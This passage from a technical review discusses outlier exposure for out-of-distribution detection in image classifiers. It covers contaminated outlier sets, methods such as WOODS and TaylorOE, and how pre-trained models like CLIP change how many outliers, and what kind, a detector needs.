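The scene sets probably overlap more with CIFAR-100 because its classes include beds and bridges. Tiny ImageNet's training and test images come from the same 200 categories, so their contamination rates should be similar. Zhu and colleagues used the training images as outliers in their experiments on outlier number, so about a quarter of the outliers for their CIFAR-100 classifier may have shown CIFAR-100 classes. A random web scrape covers many more subjects and is probably cleaner, but Yang and colleagues did not measure one.

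Choosing difficult outliers raises the contamination rate, which is probably why the hardest tiny images were not the best choice for CIFAR classifiers. Suppose 4,000 of 400,000 candidate images (1%) belong to training classes, and the method keeps the 100,000 candidates that are hardest for the network to reject. If all 4,000 are among them, the contamination rate rises to 4%.

#### Contaminated test sets

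The same overlap distorts the tests. ODIN, which adjusts a trained classifier's outputs at test time, wrongly accepted only 0.46% of Tiny ImageNet images in the usual test with CIFAR-10 as normal data. But about 12% of those images show CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector that accepted 95% of images of these classes from either dataset would accept at least 11.5% of Tiny ImageNet. ODIN must therefore have rejected nearly all the Tiny ImageNet images of CIFAR-10 classes, presumably because of their appearance rather than the objects in them.

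Yang and colleagues found that much of the difference came from resizing. The usual test images had been shrunk by a method that leaves them grainy. ODIN's error was 14.3% on Tiny ImageNet's validation images shrunk the same way. It rose to 49.9% when they used a smoother method, and to 55.0% when they also counted images of familiar objects as normal. Low error rates on the older benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence that a method can detect unfamiliar content.

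### A controlled test on CIFAR

Fukuda and Aizawa (2024), in *Taylor Outlier Exposure*, varied the contamination rate. They split CIFAR's 50,000 training images in half, used one half as labelled normal data and mixed the other half into 300K Random Images, which they treated as clean. They then fine-tuned a network already trained on CIFAR for 50 epochs, with 128 labelled images and 128 from the mixture in each batch. The design follows Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022), in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*.

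Both papers report the clean share of the outlier set; the table shows the contamination rate instead. The figures are FPR95 (the share of anomalies wrongly accepted) for ordinary OE, averaged over five runs.

| Test anomalies | CIFAR-10, 95% contaminated | 90% | 50% | Clean | CIFAR-100, 95% contaminated | 90% | 50% | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.4% | 13.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% | 93.4% | 92.4% | 80.1% | 66.1% |
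| LSUN-R (scenes, resized) | 24.7% | 13.9% | 3.8% | 2.2% | 86.3% | 81.7% | 56.5% | 51.3% |
| LSUN-C (scenes, cropped) | 9.0% | 5.4% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 54.5% | 44.7% | 20.0% | 15.7% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 29.4% | 15.9% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 86.6% | 82.2% | 59.5% | 55.4% |
| Textures | 38.3% | 23.7% | 10.4% | 6.2% | 86.7% | 83.7% | 66.1% | 57.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 38.4% | 28.7% | 16.8% | 12.4% | 86.2% | 83.4% | 64.5% | 54.6% |

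Most of the increase in FPR95 on CIFAR-10 happens above 50% contamination. The average is 4.3% with clean outliers, 4.6% at 10% contamination, 5.2% at 25% and 6.6% at 50%, but 28.1% at 95%. CIFAR-100 is more sensitive. Its average FPR95 rises from 50.1% with clean outliers to 52.5% at 25% contamination and 57.8% at 50%. At 90% and 95%, it is 78.0% and 82.3%, worse than the 74.7% of the starting network, which had not been trained on outliers.

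Katz-Samuels and colleagues got similar results for OE on CIFAR-10, except at 95% contamination, where their FPR95 on house numbers was 17.2%, compared with 28.4% in the other paper. At 90%, the figures were 13.2% and 13.1%. The two papers used the same network and batch size, but their training schedules differed, and the scores used to rank images may have differed too. At 95%, a batch has only about six true outliers, so small differences in training may matter more.

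Katz-Samuels and colleagues report classification accuracy, which Fukuda and Aizawa don't. On CIFAR-10, OE's accuracy was 94.6% with clean outliers and between 94.1% and 94.4% with contaminated ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 75.0% with clean outliers and between 72.9% and 73.6% with contaminated ones. It was lowest at 80% contamination, not at 95%.

These networks may already have been trained on the contaminating images. Katz-Samuels and colleagues' starting network had an accuracy of 94.84% on CIFAR-10, exactly the same as the network that Hendrycks and colleagues had trained on all 50,000 images. If it was the same network, it had already learned the labels of the "held-back" half. It would then be very confident about these images, so OE would penalize its predictions on them more heavily. In a web scrape, the images of training classes would be new to the network, so they might do less damage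 at the same contamination rate.

### Why OE pushes hardest on familiar images

OE pushes each logit down by its class's probability minus 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of classes. With ten classes, if the network assigns an outlier to one class with probability 0.5, that class's logit gets a push of 0.40. A training-class image with a probability of 0.991 gets a stronger push of 0.89, even though the network should keep its prediction for that image.

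The total push from each kind of image depends on its share of the batch. At 10% contamination, images of the training classes contribute 0.1 × 0.89 ≈ 0.09 and true outliers contribute 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. At 50%, the figures are 0.45 and 0.20, and at 95% they are 0.85 and 0.02. So at 10% contamination most of the push lowers confidence on true outliers, as intended, but at 95% nearly all of it lowers confidence on the training classes.

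The classification loss pushes back. For a labelled image, it raises the correct logit with a force of 1 minus the probability, which is only 0.009 at a probability of 0.991 and grows as confidence falls. Suppose that the familiar images in the outlier set are like the labelled ones, and that every image clearly belongs to one class. If *r* is the contamination rate and λ the weight of the outlier loss, the forces balance at the probability *p* where

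$$1-p=\lambda r\left(p-\frac{1}{k}\right),\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\frac{1+\lambda r/k}{1+\lambda r}$$

With ten classes and λ at 0.5, the ideal confidence on a training-class image is 0.96 at 10% contamination, 0.82 at 50% and 0.71 at 95%. The ideal confidence on a true outlier is 0.10 at every rate, because the labelled data contains no such images to raise it. An ideal network would therefore still give every training-class image higher confidence than every outlier, and its AUROC would be 100%. It would also classify as accurately as before, because the correct class would still have the highest probability.

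Ambiguous images also still get higher top probabilities than outliers. If the right answer for an image is 50% cat and 50% dog, contamination of 95% lowers its top probability to 0.37, still well above 0.10. Contamination acts like label smoothing, a common technique that trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability.

In a real outlier set, contamination is uneven across classes. Six of Tiny ImageNet's 200 categories are dog breeds, so at least 3% of its images show dogs, and dogs make up 10% of CIFAR-10. The formula uses the ratio of these shares, 0.3, which gives an ideal confidence of 0.88 for dogs, while the ideal stays at 1 for a class absent from the outliers. A detector trained with this outlier set would be more likely to mistakenly flag dogs as outliers than images of such a class.

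### Why the ideal ranking doesn't survive real training

The formula leaves out several features of the experiments, including how little weight the true outliers have. At 95% contamination, they supply a twentieth of the outlier loss, as if λ were 0.025 instead of 0.5. In theory, any positive weight is enough with long enough training, but 50 epochs of fine-tuning may be too few.

A shortage of different outliers is a less likely cause. With about six true outliers per batch, the network sees roughly 60,000 during training, if an epoch means one pass through the 25,000 labelled images. Zhu and colleagues got most of the benefit of OE from far fewer. Low weight alone can't easily explain why OE on CIFAR-100 did worse than the starting network, since training too weakly on the outliers should leave detection roughly unchanged. Fine-tuning on only half of the labelled images may explain some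 of the drop.

Memorisation is another possible cause. The formula assumes that the network treats labelled and contaminating images alike because they show the same classes. But a large network can memorise which images are which, becoming confident about the labelled dogs, for example, and unsure about the contaminating ones. A new dog photograph that resembles the contaminating ones would then look like an outlier. Memorisation might also lower classification accuracy, as happened on CIFAR-100.

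Contamination also leaves less room for error. A network that gives 0.991 to the right class and 0.001 to each of the other nine has a gap of 6.9 between the top logit and the rest. At 95% contamination, the ideal gap is only 3.1. On an outlier it should be zero. Suppose that imperfect training scatters these gaps around their ideal values with a standard deviation of 1.5 for both normal images and outliers. Then the AUROC for ranking images by their gap is

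$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{1.5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 99.9% for a gap of 6.9 and about 93% for a gap of 3.1. So contamination can hurt detection even if the network doesn't memorise anything.

Fukuda and Aizawa scored images by energy, which is minus the logarithm of the sum of an image's exponentiated logits. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes its energy but not its probabilities, and the OE term depends only on the probabilities. Even a perfect ranking by top probability therefore doesn't guarantee a perfect ranking by energy.

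They also found that the OE term was low after training with 90% contamination, both for true outliers and for the CIFAR images among them. They take this as a sign that the CIFAR images had harmed training, but the term would also drop for an ideal network. It is 6.2 at a confidence of 0.991 and about 3.2 at the ideal confidence for 90% contamination, not far above the minimum of 2.3 for an outlier. The measurement shows that the network became less confident about the familiar images, as the formula predicts, but not which of the other problems reduced detection. An experiment that added familiar images while keeping the number and weight of true outliers fixed would help to separate those problems.

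### Learning from an unlabelled mixture

Katz-Samuels and colleagues designed a method, WOODS, that expects contamination. A deployed classifier meets a stream of inputs, mostly familiar and some not, and collecting them costs almost nothing. WOODS trains on this mixture, together with the original labelled data, by solving a constrained problem:

- Accept as few images from the mixture as possible.
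- Reject at most 5% of the labelled normal images.
- Keep the classification loss below a limit, which they set at twice the loss of the starting network.

The first constraint stops the network from rejecting everything. Suppose that 90% of the mixture is familiar and that the detector rejects exactly 5% of familiar images, whether labelled or not. It then accepts 85.5% of the mixture (0.9 × 0.95), plus any outliers it misses. If it misses half of them, it accepts 90.5%. The only way to lower this figure without breaking the constraint is to reject more outliers, so the network can learn to detect them even though they aren't labelled.

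WOODS uses energy as the score and trains the network to give normal images negative energy and outliers positive energy. It replaces the accept-or-reject decision with a smooth approximation. If the network violates a constraint by more than a small tolerance at the end of an epoch, the algorithm increases the penalty for that constraint.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that the method approaches the best possible detector as the data grows. The error term is proportional to one over the clean share. If it also shrinks with the square root of the number of images, as is usual, a 95% contaminated mixture needs about 400 times as many images as a clean set for the same guarantee. The theorem covers only two classes and assumes that the network's flexibility is limited. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks may violate this assumption because they can fit random labels,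 but argue that their training restricts the flexibility in practice.

With 300K Random Images on CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 over five sets of anomalies was 59.1% for WOODS and 75.4% for OE at 95% contamination. At 50% contamination it was 47.9% for WOODS and 53.1% for OE, and with clean outliers OE was slightly better, at 45.0% against 46.6% for WOODS. The accuracy of WOODS stayed between 75.3% and 75.9% throughout, close to the starting network's 76.0%. But Katz-Samuels and colleagues chose their settings using a validation set that included known outliers, which someone with only a mixture would not have. They propose a way to validate on the mixture instead.

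#### When the mixture contains the right outliers

A contaminated set can work better than a clean one if its outliers resemble the test anomalies. Katz-Samuels and colleagues also tested a mixture of 90% CIFAR-100 images and 10% images from the same dataset they used for testing, such as house numbers for a test on house numbers. Plain OE had an average FPR95 of 18.9% with this mixture, compared with 45.0% with clean, random web images. WOODS reached 11.5% with the mixture.

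Training was longer (100 epochs instead of 50), and the outliers came from the same source as the test anomalies, so a network could use any trace of how that source's images were made. These results would apply to a deployed system only if the unfamiliar inputs it receives later resemble those it has already received. OE also lowered classification accuracy to 71.7%, more than four points below the starting network, while WOODS lowered it by about one point.

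### A loss that ignores confident images

Fukuda and Aizawa kept OE's simple training and changed only the outlier loss. Most of OE's loss on a confident prediction comes from the classes with tiny probabilities, where −log *p* is very large. Their method, TaylorOE, writes this logarithm as a series and stops after *t* terms:

$$-\log p\;\approx\;\sum_{n=1}^{t}\frac{(1-p)^n}{n}$$

(The paper prints *n*! in the denominator, which must be a misprint. With factorials, terms beyond the tenth or so would be negligible, but the experiments show that values of *t* between 20 and 300 matter.)

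Cutting the series short limits the loss for each class. With 20 terms, the loss at *p* = 0 is 3.6 instead of infinite. The effect on the forces is much larger. Differentiating the truncated loss gives a push on the logit of class *j* of

$$\frac{1}{k}\left(p_j\sum_{c=1}^{k}g_c-g_j\right),\qquad g_c=1-(1-p_c)^t$$

When *t* is very large, every *g* is 1 and the formula becomes OE's own, the probability minus 1/*k*. Suppose there are ten classes and 20 terms, and the nine classes below the top one share the remaining probability equally. For a training-class image with a top-class probability of 0.991, the push drops from 0.89 under OE to 0.02. For an outlier with a top-class probability of 0.5, it drops from 0.40 to 0.26, which is about 15 times the push on the training-class image.

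The table gives the average FPR95 over six anomaly sets in Fukuda and Aizawa's experiments. The starting network, trained without outliers, averaged 33.4% on CIFAR-10 and 74.7% on CIFAR-100.

| Contamination rate | 95% | 90% | 50% | 25% | 10% | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, OE | 28.1% | 16.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-10, WOODS | 17.8% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 4.8% | 4.6% | 4.4% |
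| CIFAR-10, TaylorOE | 11.4% | 8.7% | 5.2% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| CIFAR-100, OE | 82.3% | 78.0% | 57.8% | 52.5% | 50.5% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WOODS | 65.9% | 59.9% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 45.5% | 47.8% |
| CIFAR-100, TaylorOE | 61.3% | 50.9% | 42.8% | 42.7% | 42.1% | 41.5% |

TaylorOE was best or close to best at every contamination rate, and its advantage was largest at high rates. But on CIFAR-100 it also beat OE by almost nine points with clean outliers, so part of its gain there does not come from the images that Fukuda and Aizawa mixed in. Either the truncated loss suits CIFAR-100 better in general, or 300K Random Images already contains a fair number of CIFAR-100 classes.

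The truncated loss treats an image of a training class the same way as an outlier that the network confidently mistakes for one. If the network gives a picture of a pickup truck a probability of 0.991 for "truck", the loss barely changes this prediction, although this is the kind of mistake OE should correct. The loss also offers less protection to training-class images that are hard to classify, since the network gives them lower probabilities.

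TaylorOE seems to combine poorly with methods that make outliers harder to reject, for the same reason. When Fukuda and Aizawa added Zhu and colleagues' DivOE to TaylorOE at 50% contamination, the FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 45.5% to 47.6%. Adding DivOE to plain OE also raised it, from 54.6% to 56.9%. On CIFAR-10, DivOE lowered TaylorOE's FPR95 slightly, from 6.6% to 6.4%.

The best number of terms also varies. On CIFAR-10, with iSUN as the test anomalies, it was 20 at 90% contamination and 30 at 50%. On CIFAR-100 it was 300, the largest value tested, because probabilities spread over 100 classes are smaller and a short series would also ignore true outliers. Someone who doesn't know the contamination rate would need a validation set to choose the number of terms.

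### Sorting the images during training

A third approach is to find the familiar images and move them to the labelled data. At every epoch, Yang and colleagues cluster all the labelled and unlabelled images by their features into 1,000 groups (2,000 for CIFAR-100). If images labelled as one class make up more than 80% of a group, the unlabelled images in it get that label and join the training data for the epoch. The remaining unlabelled images serve as outliers. The next epoch starts again from the original labels, so the network can correct earlier mistakes.

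One study trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10, with uncleaned Tiny ImageNet as the outlier set, and tested it on anomalies after removing the familiar objects from them.

| Training | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 58.3% | 89.3% | 94.9% |
| OE | 50.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% |
| OE with sorting | 40.9% | 92.2% | 92.3% |
| OE with sorting and a clustering task | 36.2% | 93.8% | 92.9% |

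Yang and colleagues attribute OE's three-point loss of accuracy to contamination. But Katz-Samuels and colleagues found a loss of less than one point on CIFAR-10 even at 95% contamination, and Tiny ImageNet's contamination rate is about 12%. The training recipe may be a better explanation. Li and colleagues used the same network, number of epochs and ratio of outliers to normal images, and their accuracy also fell significantly with a different outlier set. On CIFAR-100, OE lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 70.5%, and the full sorting method lowered it to 68.5%.

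The 80% rule is strict. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 labelled dogs, and the dog breeds in Tiny ImageNet's training set add 3,000 unlabelled ones. If the network grouped all the dogs together and mixed them evenly, labelled dogs would make up about 62% of each group, and the rule would move none of the unlabelled ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimal Transport for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) reports that the method gives correct labels to fewer than 1% of the unlabelled familiar images per epoch. There are about 12,000 such images, so fewer than 120 get correct labels, and cleaner outliers are unlikely to explain the whole ten-point fall in FPR95.

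Yang and colleagues found that two simpler rules gave a higher FPR95 than clustering. One moved every image above a confidence threshold. The other moved a fixed share of the most confident images, and it did worst because it added mislabelled images from the first epoch and the errors built up.

*Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* sorts the unlabelled images by energy with two thresholds. It treats images at one end as familiar and those at the other as outliers, discards the uncertain ones in between, and retrains the network on the rest. Discarding images should do little harm when the pool is large, since detection improves only slowly beyond the first few thousand outliers. But the discarded images probably include the near outliers that are hardest for a classifier to separate from its own classes.

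## How does pre-training change the number and kind of outliers needed?

Pre-training reduces the number of outliers a detector needs, sometimes to zero. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned web images, uses no outliers and still beats detectors trained from scratch with large outlier sets on five of six one-vs-rest tests. Adding outliers improves CLIP further, mostly on images unlike web photographs. In the experiments where a few outliers gave almost perfect detection, those outliers came from the same classes as the test anomalies, which makes the task much easier than ordinary outlier exposure.

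### What a pre-trained network can already tell apart

A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 learns to separate its 100 classes. Automobiles are not one of those classes, and the training does not reward the network for giving them their own region of feature space. A network pre-trained on ImageNet-21K has already been trained to distinguish about 21,000 classes, so a class absent from CIFAR-100 probably has its own region before outlier training begins. Outlier training then only has to teach the network which regions to reject.

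Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measured how well pre-trained networks detect out-of-distribution images without training on any outliers. They took networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100 and tested them with CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution set. The table gives the AUROC for two scores, MSP and Mahalanobis distance.

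| Pre-trained network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, smaller (BiT R50x1) | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| ResNet, larger (BiT R101x3) | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4% | 90.2% | 95.3% |
| Vision Transformer combined with a ResNet | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| Vision Transformer, pre-trained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

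The best earlier result on this test was about 85%. Pre-training alone does not guarantee a better one, since the smaller ResNet scored below 82%. Labels also matter, since the last two networks classify CIFAR-100 about equally well, but the one pre-trained without labels did four points worse when scored with Mahalanobis distance.

A pre-trained network can still need outliers if its score leaves out much of the information in its features. The best network's features separate the two datasets better than its top probability does, and OE acts directly on the probabilities. The bird classifier of Zhang and colleagues also started from ImageNet pre-training, yet OE still made it much better at rejecting aircraft, cars and butterflies.

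### A few images of each test class

Fort and colleagues then added a few outliers. They kept the pre-trained network fixed and trained a small classifier on its features, with one output for each CIFAR-100 class and one for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An image's score is the total probability the classifier assigns to the CIFAR-100 classes. With only one image per outlier class, the 50,000 normal images would dominate training, so they repeated each outlier 500 times to give every class about equal weight.

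The table gives the AUROC in both directions, with and without fine-tuning the network on the normal classes first.

| Outliers per class | CIFAR-100 normal, no fine-tuning | CIFAR-100 normal, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 normal, no fine-tuning | CIFAR-10 normal, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% | 94.4% | 99.0% |
| 2 | 92.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 93.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% | 99.2% |
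| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 99.5% |

With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ten outliers, one per outlier class, raised the fine-tuned network's AUROC from 96.2% to 98.7%, removing about two thirds of its ranking errors. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, 100 outliers, again one per outlier class, removed only about 30% of the errors, from a starting AUROC of 98.5%. Part of each gain may come from replacing Mahalanobis distance with a trained score.

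Fine-tuning was worth more than extra outliers. One outlier per class with it beat 100 per class without it, in both directions. A simple model suggests why. Suppose features vary in *d* independent directions with a standard deviation of 1, and an unfamiliar class lies a distance Δ from the normal data. A linear detector that learns from plenty of normal images and *m* outliers of that class ranks new members of the class with

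$$\text{AUROC}\approx\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{\sqrt{2\left(\Delta^2+d/m\right)}}\right)$$

With *d* = 100 directions and a distance of Δ = 3, the AUROC is about 73% with one outlier, 93% with ten and 98% with 100. If better features double the distance to 6, one outlier is enough for about 98%. For a given AUROC, the number of outliers needed is proportional to *d*, so features that need fewer directions reduce it. Features that double Δ cut it by more than a factor of 16.

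#### Why this is a different test from ordinary OE

The formula and the experiment both cover new members of the classes that the outliers came from. For example, the training outliers include a ship, and the test anomalies include other ships. The classifier has in effect learned ten extra classes from a few examples each. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, gives the usual rule that the outliers must not share classes with the test anomalies. CIFAR-10 outliers hardly helped the 2018 CIFAR-100 classifier, whose test anomalies included other kinds of image.

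Fort and colleagues have in mind a team that may be willing to collect a few known outliers by hand, or that may retrain its model regularly and add each outlier it has caught. Their results are a fair guide to how quickly such a system would learn to reject the same kinds of input again, but they can't show whether it would reject a new kind. An experiment that trained on five of CIFAR-10's classes and tested on the other five would come closer to showing that.

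Some of what a detector learns from outliers may also be labelling convention. Fort and colleagues looked at the CIFAR-10 images that their network, before any outlier training, most easily mistook for CIFAR-100. A few were labelling errors, such as a fox labelled "cat". Many others were vehicles, because CIFAR-10's automobiles include vans, which are labelled "bus" in CIFAR-100. Training on one labelled van can settle where the boundary lies, but the resulting improvement is not evidence that the detector has learned to recognise unfamiliar things.

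#### Bacterial DNA

Detection improved more slowly in the same experiment on DNA sequences. The normal data was ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the test anomalies were 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pre-trained a transformer to fill in hidden characters in the sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten classes. Without outliers, its AUROC was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an older network without pre-training.

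With all the outliers treated as one class, one sequence from each of the 60 test classes raised the AUROC to 84.4%, ten from each raised it to 87.0%, and 100 from each raised it to 87.9%. The first 60 outliers brought most of the gain, as with images, but the AUROC levelled off far below 100%. The pre-training was much narrower, since it used only sequences from this benchmark, including unlabelled ones from a separate set of unfamiliar bacteria. The sequences are also just 250 characters long and may not contain enough information to separate closely related bacteria.

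### CLIP with and without outliers

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar feature vectors. Liznerski and colleagues turned it into an anomaly detector with two captions, "a photo of a ship" (or whichever class is normal) and "a photo of something". The anomaly score is the softmax probability of the second caption, computed from the image's similarity to each caption. The similarities are multiplied by 100 first because they differ so little. For example, an image with a similarity of 0.28 to the "ship" caption and 0.22 to the "something" caption gets an anomaly score of 0.2%. If its similarity to the "ship" caption were 0.20 instead, the anomaly score would be 88%.

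This detector uses no training images, normal or anomalous. Liznerski and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP to lower the same score on normal images and raise it on outliers from the collections they had used for networks trained from scratch. The last column gives the share of ranking errors that fine-tuning removed, taking 100% minus the AUROC as the error rate.

| Normal classes | From scratch with outliers (BCE) | CLIP, no training | CLIP, fine-tuned with outliers | Errors removed |
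|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-30 | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% | 17% |
| CUB (birds) | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% | 73% |
| Textures | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% | 45% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% | 52% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% | 90% |

Fine-tuning helped least on ordinary photographs of objects and birds, which resemble CLIP's training data, and most on handwritten digits, which people rarely post online with a caption naming the digit. The gains on textures and grey pictures of clothing were in between. CIFAR-10 gained little in points but a lot in relative terms, perhaps because CLIP's features needed adjusting to its small, blurry images.

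On MNIST, the pre-trained model did worse, even after fine-tuning, than a small network trained from scratch with outliers. The zero-shot result may be partly due to a poor choice of captions, because "something" is a strange alternative to a particular digit.

The table overstates what the outliers contributed, because fine-tuning also trained CLIP on the normal images for the first time. PANDA, a detector built on a network pre-trained on ImageNet, gives a cleaner comparison because both versions are tuned on the normal class, one with outliers and one without. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 96.2% without outliers and 98.9% with them, so the outliers closed about 70% of the remaining gap to 100%. Neither comparison varies the number of outliers, so neither shows whether a pre-trained model needs thousands of them for these gains or only a few.

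Liznerski and colleagues also list situations where a pre-trained model can't be used. The hardware may be too small to run one, or a publicly available network may be a security risk because attackers can inspect it. In those cases, the results for networks trained from scratch with few outliers still apply.

### Has the model already seen the anomalies?

If CLIP was pre-trained on millions of captioned images of cats and trucks, a test that uses cats and trucks as anomalies may not measure how it handles anything unfamiliar. Liznerski and colleagues write that a detector built on a pre-trained model is formally trained without anomalies, but its scores could be spurious if the pre-training data overlaps with the test data. They therefore left PANDA and similar methods, which start from ImageNet networks, out of their ImageNet comparison.

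Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the CLIP results are a reasonable test of generalisation because CLIP's creators removed data that overlapped with their evaluation tasks and found an insignificant drop in performance on average. They still call the trend towards pre-trained models "somewhat problematic".

The check addresses the worry that CLIP has memorised particular test images better than the worry that it has already seen the test classes, because a web-scale collection would still contain many other cats and trucks. An average over many tasks can also hide a large drop on a few. Class overlap is also a problem for the networks of Fort and colleagues, since ImageNet-21K covers animals and vehicles like those in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues' comparison of ImageNet classifiers showed how much such overlap can help.

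Whether the overlap matters depends on what the detector will be used for. A photo-sorting program will mostly process everyday objects, so pre-training on them is a real advantage. A detector meant to catch new kinds of object benefits less, and we can't tell how much less from scores on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. A fairer test would use anomalies that did not exist when the model was trained.

### Outliers written as text

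CLIP places images and text in the same feature space, so a word can stand in for an outlier image. Fort and colleagues gave CLIP the names of the normal and anomaly classes and, without further training, scored each image by the total probability CLIP assigned to the normal names.

| Normal data | Anomalies | Normal names only | With names of the anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
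| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.9% | 99.95% |

The two 94.7% figures have to match because both tests use the same images and names, and swapping the normal and anomalous groups only reverses the score. Ten words raised the AUROC on the first test by 25 points, and the single word "number" was enough for house numbers. But these words are again the names of the test classes. When Fort and colleagues instead used "the opposite of" plus each normal class name, which requires no knowledge of the anomalies, the AUROC on the first test was 61.4%, lower than with no outlier names.

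#### Thousands of words, chosen by distance

*Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces NegLabel, a method that chooses the words without knowing the anomalies. It takes nouns and adjectives from the WordNet dictionary, uses CLIP's text features to measure how similar each is to the normal class names, and keeps the least similar ones. An image scores as normal if it matches the class names better than these "negative labels".

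The test used the 1,000 ImageNet classes as normal data and averaged results over four sets of anomalies: plants, two scene collections, and textures. FPR95 is the share of anomalies wrongly accepted. The first row shows MCM, a CLIP version of MSP that uses only the class names.

| Negative labels | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| None (MCM) | 90.8% | 43.9% |
| 1,000 most distant | 91.6% | 36.1% |
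| 10,000 most distant | 94.2% | 25.4% |
| 20,000 most distant | 93.9% | 26.6% |
| 50,000 most distant | 92.7% | 31.7% |
| 10,000 at random | 92.0% | 34.7% |

For a large pre-trained model, the clearest evidence on number and distance shows that more negative labels are not always better. Jiang, Liu and colleagues count how many labels an image matches to explain why detection improves and then worsens as labels are added. Suppose a normal image matches each negative label with probability $p_1$ and an anomaly with a higher probability $p_2$. With *M* independent labels, the average counts are $Mp_1$ and $Mp_2$, so the gap between them grows in proportion to *M*, while their random spread grows only with the square root of *M*. If $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, a detector that accepts 95% of normal images wrongly accepts about 14% of anomalies with 1,000 labels and almost none with 10,000.

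The result reverses if the added labels don't separate the groups. If the same 1,000 useful labels are joined by 9,000 that both kinds of image match 2% of the time, the share of anomalies accepted rises from 14% to about 81%, because the added labels contribute random variation but no difference between the groups. NegLabel adds the most distant words first, so a longer list includes words closer to the normal classes. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the selected words as the most distant 15% of the dictionary. If that is 10,000 labels, then 50,000 is about three quarters of all the candidates, which may be why the 50,000-label row does little better than a random 10,000.

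Distant words worked better as outliers for CLIP with frozen weights, whereas near images usually help a classifier more in training. This is probably because CLIP isn't trained on the outliers. A word such as "van" will match many photographs of a normal class such as "minibus", and CLIP can't learn to tell them apart, while a classifier trained on pictures of vans can move its boundary to separate the two.

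Other methods choose the words differently. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (2021) trains a text generator to propose labels for each test image. Its AUROC on the ImageNet test was only 81.8%, below MCM's, and Jiang, Liu and colleagues suspect that the generator struggles with so many normal classes. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) uses a language model to find near outliers by naming classes that look like the normal ones, such as animals resembling a horse. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) condenses a large set of class names into a few prototypes and generates additional hard prototypes.

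#### Training on text instead of images

Text can also replace outlier images in the OE loss. Park, Mok and colleagues (2023), in *On the Powerfulness of Textual Outlier Exposure for Visual OoD Detection*, trained a linear classifier on image features from a frozen CLIP, using the features of short texts as outliers. Text and image features occupy somewhat different regions even in CLIP, so the researchers added noise to the text features to narrow the gap. Without the noise, the classifier could learn to reject features just because they came from text, much as it could learn to recognise outlier photographs by traces of resizing.

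One study compared images from four datasets with those datasets' class names as training outliers. The normal data was 20 ImageNet classes, and the anomalies were ten others. Without outliers, the FPR95 (the share of anomalies wrongly accepted as normal) was 21.5%.

| Source of outliers | Images | FPR95, images | Class names | FPR95, class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 5,640 | 29.8% | 47 | 19.6% |
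| Places (scenes) | 10,000 | 13.6% | 50 | 15.4% |
| SUN (scenes) | 10,000 | 18.6% | 50 | 15.0% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 10,000 | 36.2% | 110 | 13.4% |

Around 50 to 100 names did better than thousands of images in three of the four cases. Two of the image sets made detection worse than using no outliers, while every set of names improved it. But training lasted 300 epochs for text and 25 for images, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of text. The AUROC gaps are also small except on iNaturalist, and the AUROC was already 96.3% without outliers.

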